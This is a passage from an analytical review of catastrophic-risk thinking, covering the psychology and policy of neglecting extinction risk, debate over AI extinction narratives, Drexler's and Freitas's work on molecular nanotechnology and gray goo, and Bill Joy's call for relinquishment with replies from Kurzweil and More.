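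Societies sometimes solve problems of shared responsibility after seeing the damage, as when a fishing community agrees on quotas after its catch collapses. The legal scholar Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies cannot learn this way from rare catastrophes. People have no memory of an event that has never happened, and very large numbers of deaths leave them numb. The threat of punishment also deters less, because a company that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion accident has nothing more to lose from one a thousand times worse.

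Wiener argues that the strongest reason to act in advance is that people cannot learn from experience. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because people can often resolve it safely by trial and error. He also observes that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophic risks, while the public worries more about dangers it has recently experienced. This difference could arise because the public overlooks rare dangers, or because people who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it.

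The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2006) collected relevant psychological experiments in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, the draft of a chapter published in 2008. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. Many who live on flood plains refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, and recent floods seem to set the limit of the losses they prepare for. Dams can increase the average yearly damage, because floods come less often and people take fewer precautions. Yudkowsky suggests that people may likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

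People are also insensitive to numbers. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In a study of drinking water, people would pay only about four times as much, $15.23 instead of $3.78, when the risk of death was 600 times larger. If people respond to catastrophes this way, they will pay little more to reduce a danger to a billion lives than a danger to a million.

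### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested attitudes to extinction using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts only deaths would choose the first difference, while someone who shares Bostrom's view that the main loss is humanity's future would choose the second.

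The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. A third group of 196 Oxford students saw only two of the versions. The table gives the percentage who thought the difference between 80 and 100 per cent was greater.

| Version of the question | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23 | 19 | 37 |
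| The victims are zebras | 44 | 35 | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

In the American sample, the difference between the results for the sterilisation version and the basic version could be due to chance. The researchers also gave the basic version to people who considered existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected thought the difference between 80 and 100 per cent was greater.

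Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think first of the immediate victims and overlook the distant future unless someone mentions it. In the last version, participants had to assume a wonderful future, so their answers do not show what they would think about the real one after more reflection. The experiments also leave much of the neglect unexplained, because a person who cares only about immediate deaths still has strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 80 per cent of humanity.

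Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people give extinction lower priority when they have to rank it against other issues. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When 251 others ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

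The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. These figures may be too high, since people give much lower estimates when they answer in odds. The median American in the first sample thought the risk would have to reach 30 per cent before it became the top priority.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. One group first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not change how participants divided resources between extinction and present needs. In another experiment, a short lesson on expected value did not change those priorities either. The participants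 may simply have put present suffering first, which would be a moral choice that better arithmetic would not change.

Many people also seem to think the world is already making a large effort. The median American guessed that 2 per cent of world income, about $2 trillion a year, goes to reducing the risk of extinction, and thought the share should be 11 per cent. Actual spending would come near 2 per cent only if counted very broadly, perhaps by including much of the world's spending on clean energy.

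### Officials and economists

A politician who shares these concerns may still gain little by acting on them. The writer Nassim Taleb, whom Yudkowsky quotes, points out that anyone can add up the cost of a preventive measure, but if no disaster happens, it is hard to tell whether the measure worked.

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, just before COVID-19, a senior epidemiologist predicted that countries would take pandemics seriously only once something had happened, as the United States had with terrorism after September 2001. The epidemiologist also said that public health agencies struggled to get steady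 funding from year to year.

Interviewees also described more ordinary obstacles. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. An expert on health security described asking a finance ministry for money for "preparedness", a word with no standard meaning in a budget. These problems may be easier to solve than rivalry between states. One interviewee helped a congressional staff member change a few words in a directive, and the change sent a significant amount of money to relevant ethics research. Nathan and Hyams found their participants through trusted contacts and referrals, so the interviews are evidence of some reasons for inaction but not of how common each one is.

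Leigh thinks his own profession has contributed to the neglect. Economists are used to studying losses from which an economy recovers, such as recessions and wars. He adapts a standard measure of social welfare to include extinction:

W = E ∫ e<sup>−ρt</sup> u(c<sub>t</sub>) S<sub>t</sub> dt

Here u(c<sub>t</sub>) is people's wellbeing from consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future, and E means an average over possible futures. S<sub>t</sub> is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers consumption for a few years, but extinction sets S<sub>t</sub> to 0 from then on, which eliminates all later wellbeing.

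Discounting can make that loss look small. Leigh notes that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. He wants economists to ask how a new technology affects the chance of extinction as well as productivity. Some already do, and several of the models he cites date from 2024 or later.

### The case for low attention

Giving a risk little attention may be reasonable if the evidence for it is weak. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. On that record, almost any public health problem deserves more money than bioterrorism. But he argues that the attackers lacked the ability to do worse, and that this ability is becoming cheaper. Researchers have made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered for about $100,000. If the technology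 is changing that quickly, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, but someone still has to show that a terrorist group could do what trained researchers did.

Leigh also argues that uncertainty is a reason to spend more, because nobody can learn from extinction and try again. That is a good reason to study a danger before it arrives, but it does not show how much to spend, since an estimate of the risk can be too high as well as too low, and expensive measures may not work.

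Psychological biases cannot settle the question either. Yudkowsky warns readers to find the factual errors in an opponent's argument before diagnosing the opponent's biases. Some biases also exaggerate dangers. For example, vivid details can make a threat seem more likely. One group of business students would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on a flight home from Thailand, but another group would pay only $7.44 for cover on the entire trip. Similarly, a detailed story about one kind of attack may draw money away from hospitals and emergency services that would help in many disasters.

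Alarm can also feed on itself, because repetition makes a danger seem more plausible and so leads to more repetition. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. They think campaigns that spread alarm this way sometimes do good and sometimes do harm, and they suggest giving civil servants more protection from mass demands for new rules. Wiener, who favours precaution, warns that measures against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another. For example, a laboratory that collects dangerous viruses to develop vaccines might leak a virus.

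Others object that present harms have identifiable victims. Someone who loses a job to a biased hiring program, or whose face appears in a fake pornographic video, needs help now. In reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today, *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and a possible distraction for policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

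### Does talk of extinction distract people?

People already being harmed have a strong claim to help, but helping them conflicts with preventing catastrophes only if the two compete for the same concern, time or money. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether they compete for public concern. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

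In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, the headlines about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment, with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, gave some sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Participants' rating of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, where participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

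The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible there, because a legislative committee that spends a month on one bill cannot spend that month on another.

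*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts by increasing hype and investment. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. But it accepts that warnings could distract if they are abstract, concern only future systems and play down present harms.

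### Whether AI is still neglected

AI risk no longer lacks political attention. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and lawmakers have since proposed bills to ban superintelligence. Leigh lists nine countries and the European Union as members of a network of AI safety institutes. But warning of extinction is still a poor way to rally the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. A politician could therefore win support for controls on AI from voters who care little about the extinction risk that worries many experts.

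More attention can leave a field short of money and still change where the next donation does most good, because an extra dollar usually achieves less in a field that already has a large budget. AI safety could therefore no longer be an unusually good place for a small donor to give, even if spending on it is far below the level that Jones's central assumptions justify.

A larger budget also does not always make a technology safer. Leigh counts research, testing and monitoring as defences against dangerous AI, along with institutions willing to slow a release when warning signs appear. Most of the new safety institutes can test a model and report their findings, but cannot stop a company from releasing it.

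## Molecular nanotechnology and Drexler's plan to prepare for it

Nanotechnology in the broad sense is any work with matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and companies already sell many of its products. The machines that worried Drexler belong to a narrower and still largely hypothetical field, molecular nanotechnology. Its central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that would build products atom by atom, possibly including copies of itself. "Atom by atom" is a simplification, because the designs Drexler defends would add small reactive molecules. In this process, called mechanosynthesis, a computer-controlled device holds a molecule against a chosen spot on the object under construction, where it forms a chemical bond.

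One assembler would be far too slow to make anything of useful size, but self-copying would solve that problem. If each machine could copy itself in 100 seconds, one would become a billion in 50 minutes.

The same doubling makes the machines dangerous. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. Artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time, could crowd out real ones with inedible foliage. People in the field called this the gray goo problem. The machines need not be gray or gooey, but the name is a reminder that they could outcompete life without being worth anything. Drexler also feared that a government with assemblers could build an arsenal in days and, if it no longer needed its people as workers, might discard them.

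### The plan of 1986

Drexler's plan starts when somebody gets assemblers. He called whoever got them first the "leading force" and expected a government or group of governments to control it.

Two premises shape the rest of Drexler's plan. The first is that dangerous replicators (self-copying machines) are far simpler to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Building the defences would also require assemblers, so even diligent preparation would leave a dangerous period before the defences were ready. The second is that only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could indefinitely stop everyone else from developing assemblers. The leading force would therefore have no defence at the start and no lasting monopoly, so most of the plan is about gaining time.

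It would begin by isolating its assemblers behind several walls or in laboratories in space. It would also limit how often they could copy themselves, using the counters and special nutrients described earlier, and keep them from evolving. Each machine would carry several copies of its instructions, repair any errors by comparing them, and stop working before serious damage built up. Drexler noted that most computer programs fail when altered at random, so machines running them would be poor at evolving.

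Theft and independent invention would be harder to prevent. To make them less tempting, the leading force would offer everyone limited assemblers, which would make houses, computers or toothbrushes but not weapons or unrestricted assemblers. Scientists and engineers, who need more freedom, would get sealed laboratories. Drexler imagined a device the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer and holds millions of assemblers in a space no wider than a human hair. Its user could build anything inside, even a voracious replicator, but only information could come out. If anyone tried to break in, sensors would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. Useful designs would go through a public safety review before limited assemblers could make them.

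The leading force would also hide how it had built the first assemblers. Drexler expected them to come from crude protein machines that would soon be obsolete, so the force could destroy the records without slowing its own work. He regarded this as only a delaying tactic.

The time gained would go into building active shields, automated defences that seek out and destroy dangerous self-copying machines much as white blood cells attack germs. Engineers and hobbyists would develop them by competing inside sealed laboratories, some designing attackers and others defenders. Promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler hoped that automated engineering systems could do the design work a million times faster than people. This hope was ambitious, particularly since he considered advanced AI a danger comparable to replicators.

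### Trust in the leading force

Drexler asked readers to pretend "for the moment" that well-meaning people made policy for the leading force, but his whole plan depends on this assumption. He expected the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and, if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, to use it to keep opponents from catching up. The shields would then face only what attackers could gather in secret. Without that dominance, they might face the resources of whole states, in a contest whose outcome Drexler admitted would be hard to predict.

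Drexler rejected conquest as a way of suppressing research, partly because nobody could be sure that the conqueror would restrain itself. The same doubt applies to a leading force that allows no rivals. He proposed relying on the institutions of liberal democracy, including checks and balances and a free press, with as much openness as the work allowed and an invitation to the Soviet Union to take part. These safeguards are sensible, but they conflict with other parts of the plan. For example, the leading force would destroy records, which would prevent the public from scrutinising them.

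Drexler wanted shields that would protect the democracies without threatening their rivals. One example was an automatic defence in space that would fire at any massive launch of missiles, whichever side launched them. No general would command it, and other countries could inspect the design. He also wanted the democracies to leave other governments in control of their own territory. But a shield against microscopic replicators would have to work inside those governments' territory, and foreign inspectors would need to be certain that its builders had kept no hidden way to control it. Drexler thought that falling even a day behind could be fatal, so a rival would have good reason to fear any power that planned to stay ahead.

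### Whether defence can win

Nobody could yet design a shield, so Drexler argued from analogy that one was possible. Cells use molecular machines against viruses, bodies use white blood cells against bacteria, and societies use police against criminals. In each case the defenders face attackers similar to themselves, and have prepared positions, local knowledge and large reserves. Molecular defences have survived a billion years of this competition.

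These examples show that defence can work well enough for life to continue, but a shield would have to work better. A species can survive an epidemic that kills many of its members, and the survivors may pass on their resistance, but a replicator that consumed the biosphere would leave no survivors. Drexler conceded that failures have been common in nature, and the worst are easy to overlook because the species that lost are extinct. Immune systems also evolved alongside the germs they fight, whereas a human attacker could study a shield, design something it had never encountered and choose when to release it.

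Drexler would reply that the leading force could explore almost every possible threat in advance, but that depends on its having a million years of automated engineering. If its lead amounted to a few months of ordinary engineering, the analogy would be a weak reason to expect success. Joy's objection that the shield is itself a danger would apply even if the shield worked.

### Freitas's calculations

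Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to put numbers on the threat. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimated that the smallest replicator able to live on all kinds of biomass would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. With no other limits, the total mass of the machines would grow as

M = M<sub>0</sub>e<sup>t/τ</sup>

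where M<sub>0</sub> is the mass of the first machine, t is the time elapsed and τ is the copying time. One machine weighing 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms could then turn all the carbon in living things, about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, into copies of itself in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Real machines would be slower. The wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from a single release, although an attacker who used 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours. Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that the conversion would give off 100 megajoules per kilogram, or 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules for the whole biosphere. An Earth 4°C warmer would radiate roughly 10<sup>16</sup> watts more into space. To keep the warming to 4°C, the machines would have to spread their work over about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 20 months. If they worked faster,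 they would heat the planet more and people would notice sooner.

Freitas concluded that all the scenarios he examined seemed to permit early detection if somebody was watching. But his figure of 20 months assumes inefficient chemistry, and Drexler had suggested that very efficient machines might give off a thousandth as much heat. Such machines could finish in about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and thought that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be inefficient.

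Freitas's "gray dust" scenario leaves even less time. These airborne machines would build themselves from gases in the air, using sunlight for power. They would block 1 per cent of the sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days. Instruments of the time could not detect a change much smaller than 1 per cent, so defenders would have about three and a half hours to respond, unless better dust monitors gave an earlier warning. Freitas proposed releasing 88 kilograms of defensive machines from each of a million sites to sweep the air with microscopic nets. This would work only if the machines were already built and in place.

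A deliberate attack could be harder to stop. The machines might multiply quietly, then stop copying and start destroying. While they were multiplying, the defenders would have the advantage, because they could stockpile their own machines and because wrecking a machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction began, only the stockpile would help. Freitas illustrated how much surveillance early detection might take by describing 10<sup>21</sup> monitoring machines that would visit every cell on Earth, except bacteria, about once a year. Whoever ran that system could look inside every living body, so people would have to trust its operators at least as much as Drexler's leading force.

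For the present, he recommended using infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, a long-term programme of research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous machines that forage and copy themselves, though computer simulations could continue. The moratorium would have been a fine-grained relinquishment within a plan for preparation, and it would have meant giving up very little, since nobody could build such machines.

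*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message posted to a mailing list in May 2000, objected that even if Freitas was right about everything, the world would have to survive other dangers before it faced gray goo. These included jet fighters made of diamond-like material and mass-produced nuclear weapons.

### Rules for developers and a locked factory

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, turned the technical safeguards into rules for developers. The first version came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 (Jacobstein, 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) sets out the early rules, which bar machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Under these rules, developers should encrypt a machine's instructions so that any copying error scrambles them,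 leaving no useful mutations, make the machine depend on instructions broadcast from outside, and set a date when it stops working. Insurers could offer discounts to organisations that complied.

The guidelines were voluntary, and no one had built a machine they applied to. In June 2000 Zyvex became the first company to support them, but two of its scientists, Freitas and Ralph Merkle, had helped write them. In 2003, however, the House of Representatives passed a bill, with wording based partly on the guidelines, that called for a study of safeguards for self-replicating machines, including encryption and defensive technologies. Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Discussion still continued, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) records a workshop on standards and guidelines for responsible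 nanotechnology in March 2005. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines*, the sixth version came out in April 2006, in time for a presentation to a Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology.

In that version, Jacobstein accepted that skilled opponents could reprogram an artificial immune system to attack itself, as the body does in autoimmune disease, and that attackers and defenders might keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

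The most important change was to the design of the machines. Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in a 2004 paper, which Freitas (2006) quotes at length in *Molecular Manufacturing*, that free-roaming self-copying machines were unnecessary because a factory of fixed molecular tools could be just as productive. Gray goo would need to move about, protect itself from its surroundings, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and build copies of itself from the result. The factory's tools could only build, and would be inert outside it. An accidental outbreak would be practically impossible, though somebody could still build a replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons were a more pressing concern, because they would be easier to make and more likely to attract investment.

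Phoenix and Treder had already described a controlled version of this factory. It would be about the size of a microwave oven and would need a central controller's permission before making anything. Every approved design would carry a cryptographic signature, and a factory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself. Ordinary designers could work with ready-made blocks of a billion atoms each, which are small enough for almost any product but too large for building a new molecular factory. The first factories should be widely available, since scarcity would encourage a black market and independent projects.

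Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who got around the scheme's controls could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it. They still thought the controls could be made "virtually unbreakable", which is a bold claim for a device that would sit in millions of homes. The body that approved designs would also have power over much of the world's manufacturing. Phoenix and Treder discussed at length how to stop users from abusing the factories, but left the rules for that body to later papers.

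### Smalley's dismissal and Drexler's reply

The chemist Richard Smalley thought there was nothing to prepare for. According to the subtitle of his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), nanoscale robots would "never" appear. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a form of carbon, and was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology.

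Smalley's article gave two reasons why an assembler would not work. It would have to control every atom near the site of a reaction, which is only about a nanometre across, and its fingers would be too fat to fit there because they would be made of atoms too. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and often fail to come off in the right place.

In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters introduced by Baum (2003), Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, guide reactions between molecules without gripping each atom, and he said assemblers could do the same. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes,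 and that computers and conveyors would bring molecules together in the right positions and keep other molecules apart, preventing most unwanted reactions.

Smalley did not think that positioning molecules was enough to control how they react. He argued that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but not the desired one, and he had seen no convincing evidence that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". This was a better argument than the one about fingers, since Drexler had calculations but few experiments. But it does not justify saying "never", because a short list could be enough if it included the reactions needed for the carbon structures in many of Drexler's designs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also points out that Smalley's finger problems are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to self-copying itself.

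Both men thought public safety was at stake. Smalley accused Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children", and feared that such talk would reduce public support for the field. Drexler thought that false assurances that molecular nanotechnology was impossible would leave the United States unprepared and eventually cause a backlash against researchers.

Official reviews did not settle the dispute. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a report connected with the funder Open Philanthropy, describes two. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society reported that most scientists thought mechanical self-copying robots impossible, but it relied heavily on Smalley's objections. In 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but declined to treat them as reliable predictions and recommended funding experiments. On this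 evidence, a government had good reason to expect no assemblers soon, but much less reason to conclude that they would never be built.

### What researchers have built since

Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, disease and pollution. By late 2026 nobody had built a molecular assembler, let alone a factory that could copy itself.

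But researchers have begun to carry out mechanosynthesis. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (Kirby, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and joining them step by step into chains. The work used a form of scanning tunnelling microscopy, which can move single atoms as well as image them. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes adding and removing chosen atoms or small groups of atoms in three dimensions to make carbon and silicon structures that nobody had reported before.

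These results weaken Smalley's sticky-fingers objection, because the tools released their loads where the researchers wanted them. His point about the short list remains unanswered, because the experiments cover only a few kinds of reaction. The laboratory microscopes, which add a few atoms to a surface and cannot copy themselves, are also far less capable than Drexler's factories, in which each device would perform more than a million operations a second and the whole system could build its own replacement.

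### What the planning cost and achieved

The planning cost little. GiveWell found that the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, not all of it for this subject, and that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The US government's 2015 budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but no focused programme to build Drexler's factories.

The warnings may also have done harm in less visible ways. Before a talk near Houston, Smalley read 30 of the best student essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about the future. Still, the size of the federal budget suggests that such fears did not leave the wider field short of money. Drexler attributed the slow progress towards his own goal to disagreement about whether it was feasible, while the physicist Richard Jones told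 GiveWell that the main obstacle was the difficulty of the science. If Jones was right, neither the warnings nor Smalley's dismissal had much effect on the pace of progress.

The best result of the planning was the move from free-roaming replicators to fixed factories, which gave future developers a way to avoid accidental gray goo while keeping the technology's main benefits. The political half of Drexler's plan became outdated much faster. He had designed it around a contest with the Soviet Union, which broke up five years after his book appeared, and by 2006 Jacobstein was pointing to China's research programme instead. The technical work did not produce an active shield. In 2015 Drexler knew of no technical research agenda that might help reduce the risks, although he suggested designing factories that could make only a limited range of products.

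GiveWell judged that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk, and that policy research might be better left until experts agreed more about whether and when it would arrive. Drexler and Phoenix thought dangerous forms might be possible within a decade, but only with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three people interviewed expected it to take longer. All five thought a sudden leap in dangerous capability would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless there was a secret crash programme. On that view, the most useful preparation for now is to have someone monitor experiments like those of 2026, and to fund more detailed plans if the list of reliable reactions grows or the tools become much faster.

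## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies to it

Bill Joy read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and felt reassured by its picture of future abundance. Physicists later convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. Two conversations changed his mind. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. The following summer a physicist told him that electronics made of single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's account of the dangers, found some of the safeguards naive, and in April 2000 published his own essay in *Wired*, a magazine that had promoted new technology for years.

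Joy's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included AI) could produce things that copy themselves.
2. Small groups and even individuals will be able to use these technologies destructively, because knowledge alone will be enough.
3. People cannot escape the danger by moving into space.
4. Defensive shields would come too late, or would be as dangerous as the things they guard against.
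5. The only realistic course is therefore to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies, which means limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy thought the new technologies differed from older weapons mainly because a single machine or germ could copy itself many times, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In genetics, he feared a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist takes revenge for the murder of his family. Joy also pointed out that companies were developing these technologies for profit, and that nobody profits from publicising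 the dangers.

Joy objected that settling other planets, which some people had suggested as a precaution, would leave most of humanity behind, and that the settlers might take the same problems with them. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke on shields. Clarke thought that a complete defence against nuclear missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology behind it would also produce far worse weapons. Joy feared that Drexler's active shields could similarly attack the biosphere, and he expected defences against engineered germs and robots to have side effects just as bad.

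The weakest premise is that shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they protect against. This is plausible for a swarm of machines patrolling the whole biosphere, but vaccines and wastewater monitoring are also defences, and neither is as dangerous as a plague. If some defences are safe and arrive in time, limiting the technology is not the only realistic course, though it may still be the best one.

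Joy also expected nanotechnology too early, thinking the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. His prediction that computers could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030 looks much better.

### How Joy would enforce it

Joy wanted inspections like those proposed for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would resist showing inspectors their trade secrets, so he suggested new legal protection for intellectual property. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action. Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and would have to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

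Joy's second premise, that knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction, would make relinquishment harder to verify because inspectors would find little to inspect. Joy proposed acting early, since ideas can be copied freely and nobody can take them back once they spread. But governments would then have to restrict research while its dangers were still uncertain and its benefits still looked attractive.

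Joy cited as precedents the American renunciation of biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He described the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control as a missed chance, and he hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help build a habit of relinquishment. These all involve giving up weapons, whereas Joy wanted limits on dual-use fields that also promise cures and cheap goods. He did not say exactly what he would stop. He was not against all genetic engineering, since he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, but many of his critics answered him as if he wanted to close whole fields.

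### Kurzweil's fine-grained version

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy that the technologies were feasible and dangerous, and wrote that he often defended Joy against people who doubted this. He disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. Kurzweil thought it impossible to abandon nanotechnology as a field, because it resulted from engineers in every industry making things smaller for their own reasons. He expected a broad ban to drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

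He proposed fine-grained relinquishment instead. Besides the guideline against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, he suggested a ban on machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Machines would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, a design Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture.

Living cells carry their instructions in their DNA, so this safeguard does not work in biology, as Kurzweil acknowledged. The gap is serious because he expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, long before anyone could build a self-copying machine. Against such threats he relied on regulators, new defences and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his plan would also reduce privacy somewhat.

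Kurzweil was reassured by the record of computer viruses, whose harm he thought was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. When critics objected that computer viruses do not kill people, he replied that a deadly threat would provoke a much more intense response. It probably would, but an intense response can still fail. A plague may kill people before anyone has a vaccine, and deaths cannot be reversed the way lost files can be restored from a backup.

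In a later article that the Foresight Institute quotes, Kurzweil described the development of defences as a race to which "there is no alternative". But in 2005 he and Joy jointly condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and called for international agreements to limit such publications, as Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. They could agree because the proposal was narrow and would have let most influenza research continue.

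### More's objections

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) came from the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. In it, the philosopher Max More argued that relinquishment was both unworkable and unethical. He thought the world's six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had not even stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Reckless or hostile developers would ignore even fine-grained rules, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences.

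Max More is right that voluntary rules bind only those who accept them, but that does not mean responsible developers should speed up. Open societies publish much of their research, and other people can copy it. Faster research could therefore help attackers as well as defenders, and whether it made anyone safer would depend on which gained more.

More's ethical objection was that Joy ignored the harm caused by waiting. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment is a similar bargain only if it also requires little sacrifice, and More thought it would condemn billions of people to die of diseases that the new technologies could cure.

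The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If a technology would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would result in 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. A halt would save as many people, on average, if it cut the chance that all 8 billion people now alive would be killed by 0.75 percentage points. Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction, from all causes, is at least 30 per cent. If the risk is 30 per cent, a halt would only have to remove a fortieth of it to make up for the delay. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, even removing all of it would not justify the delay, at least for someone who counts only people now alive.

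More added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, that would not settle the matter for him, because he also valued the free search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. People may accept risks to their own lives for such reasons, but imposing those risks on everyone else is harder to justify.

### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

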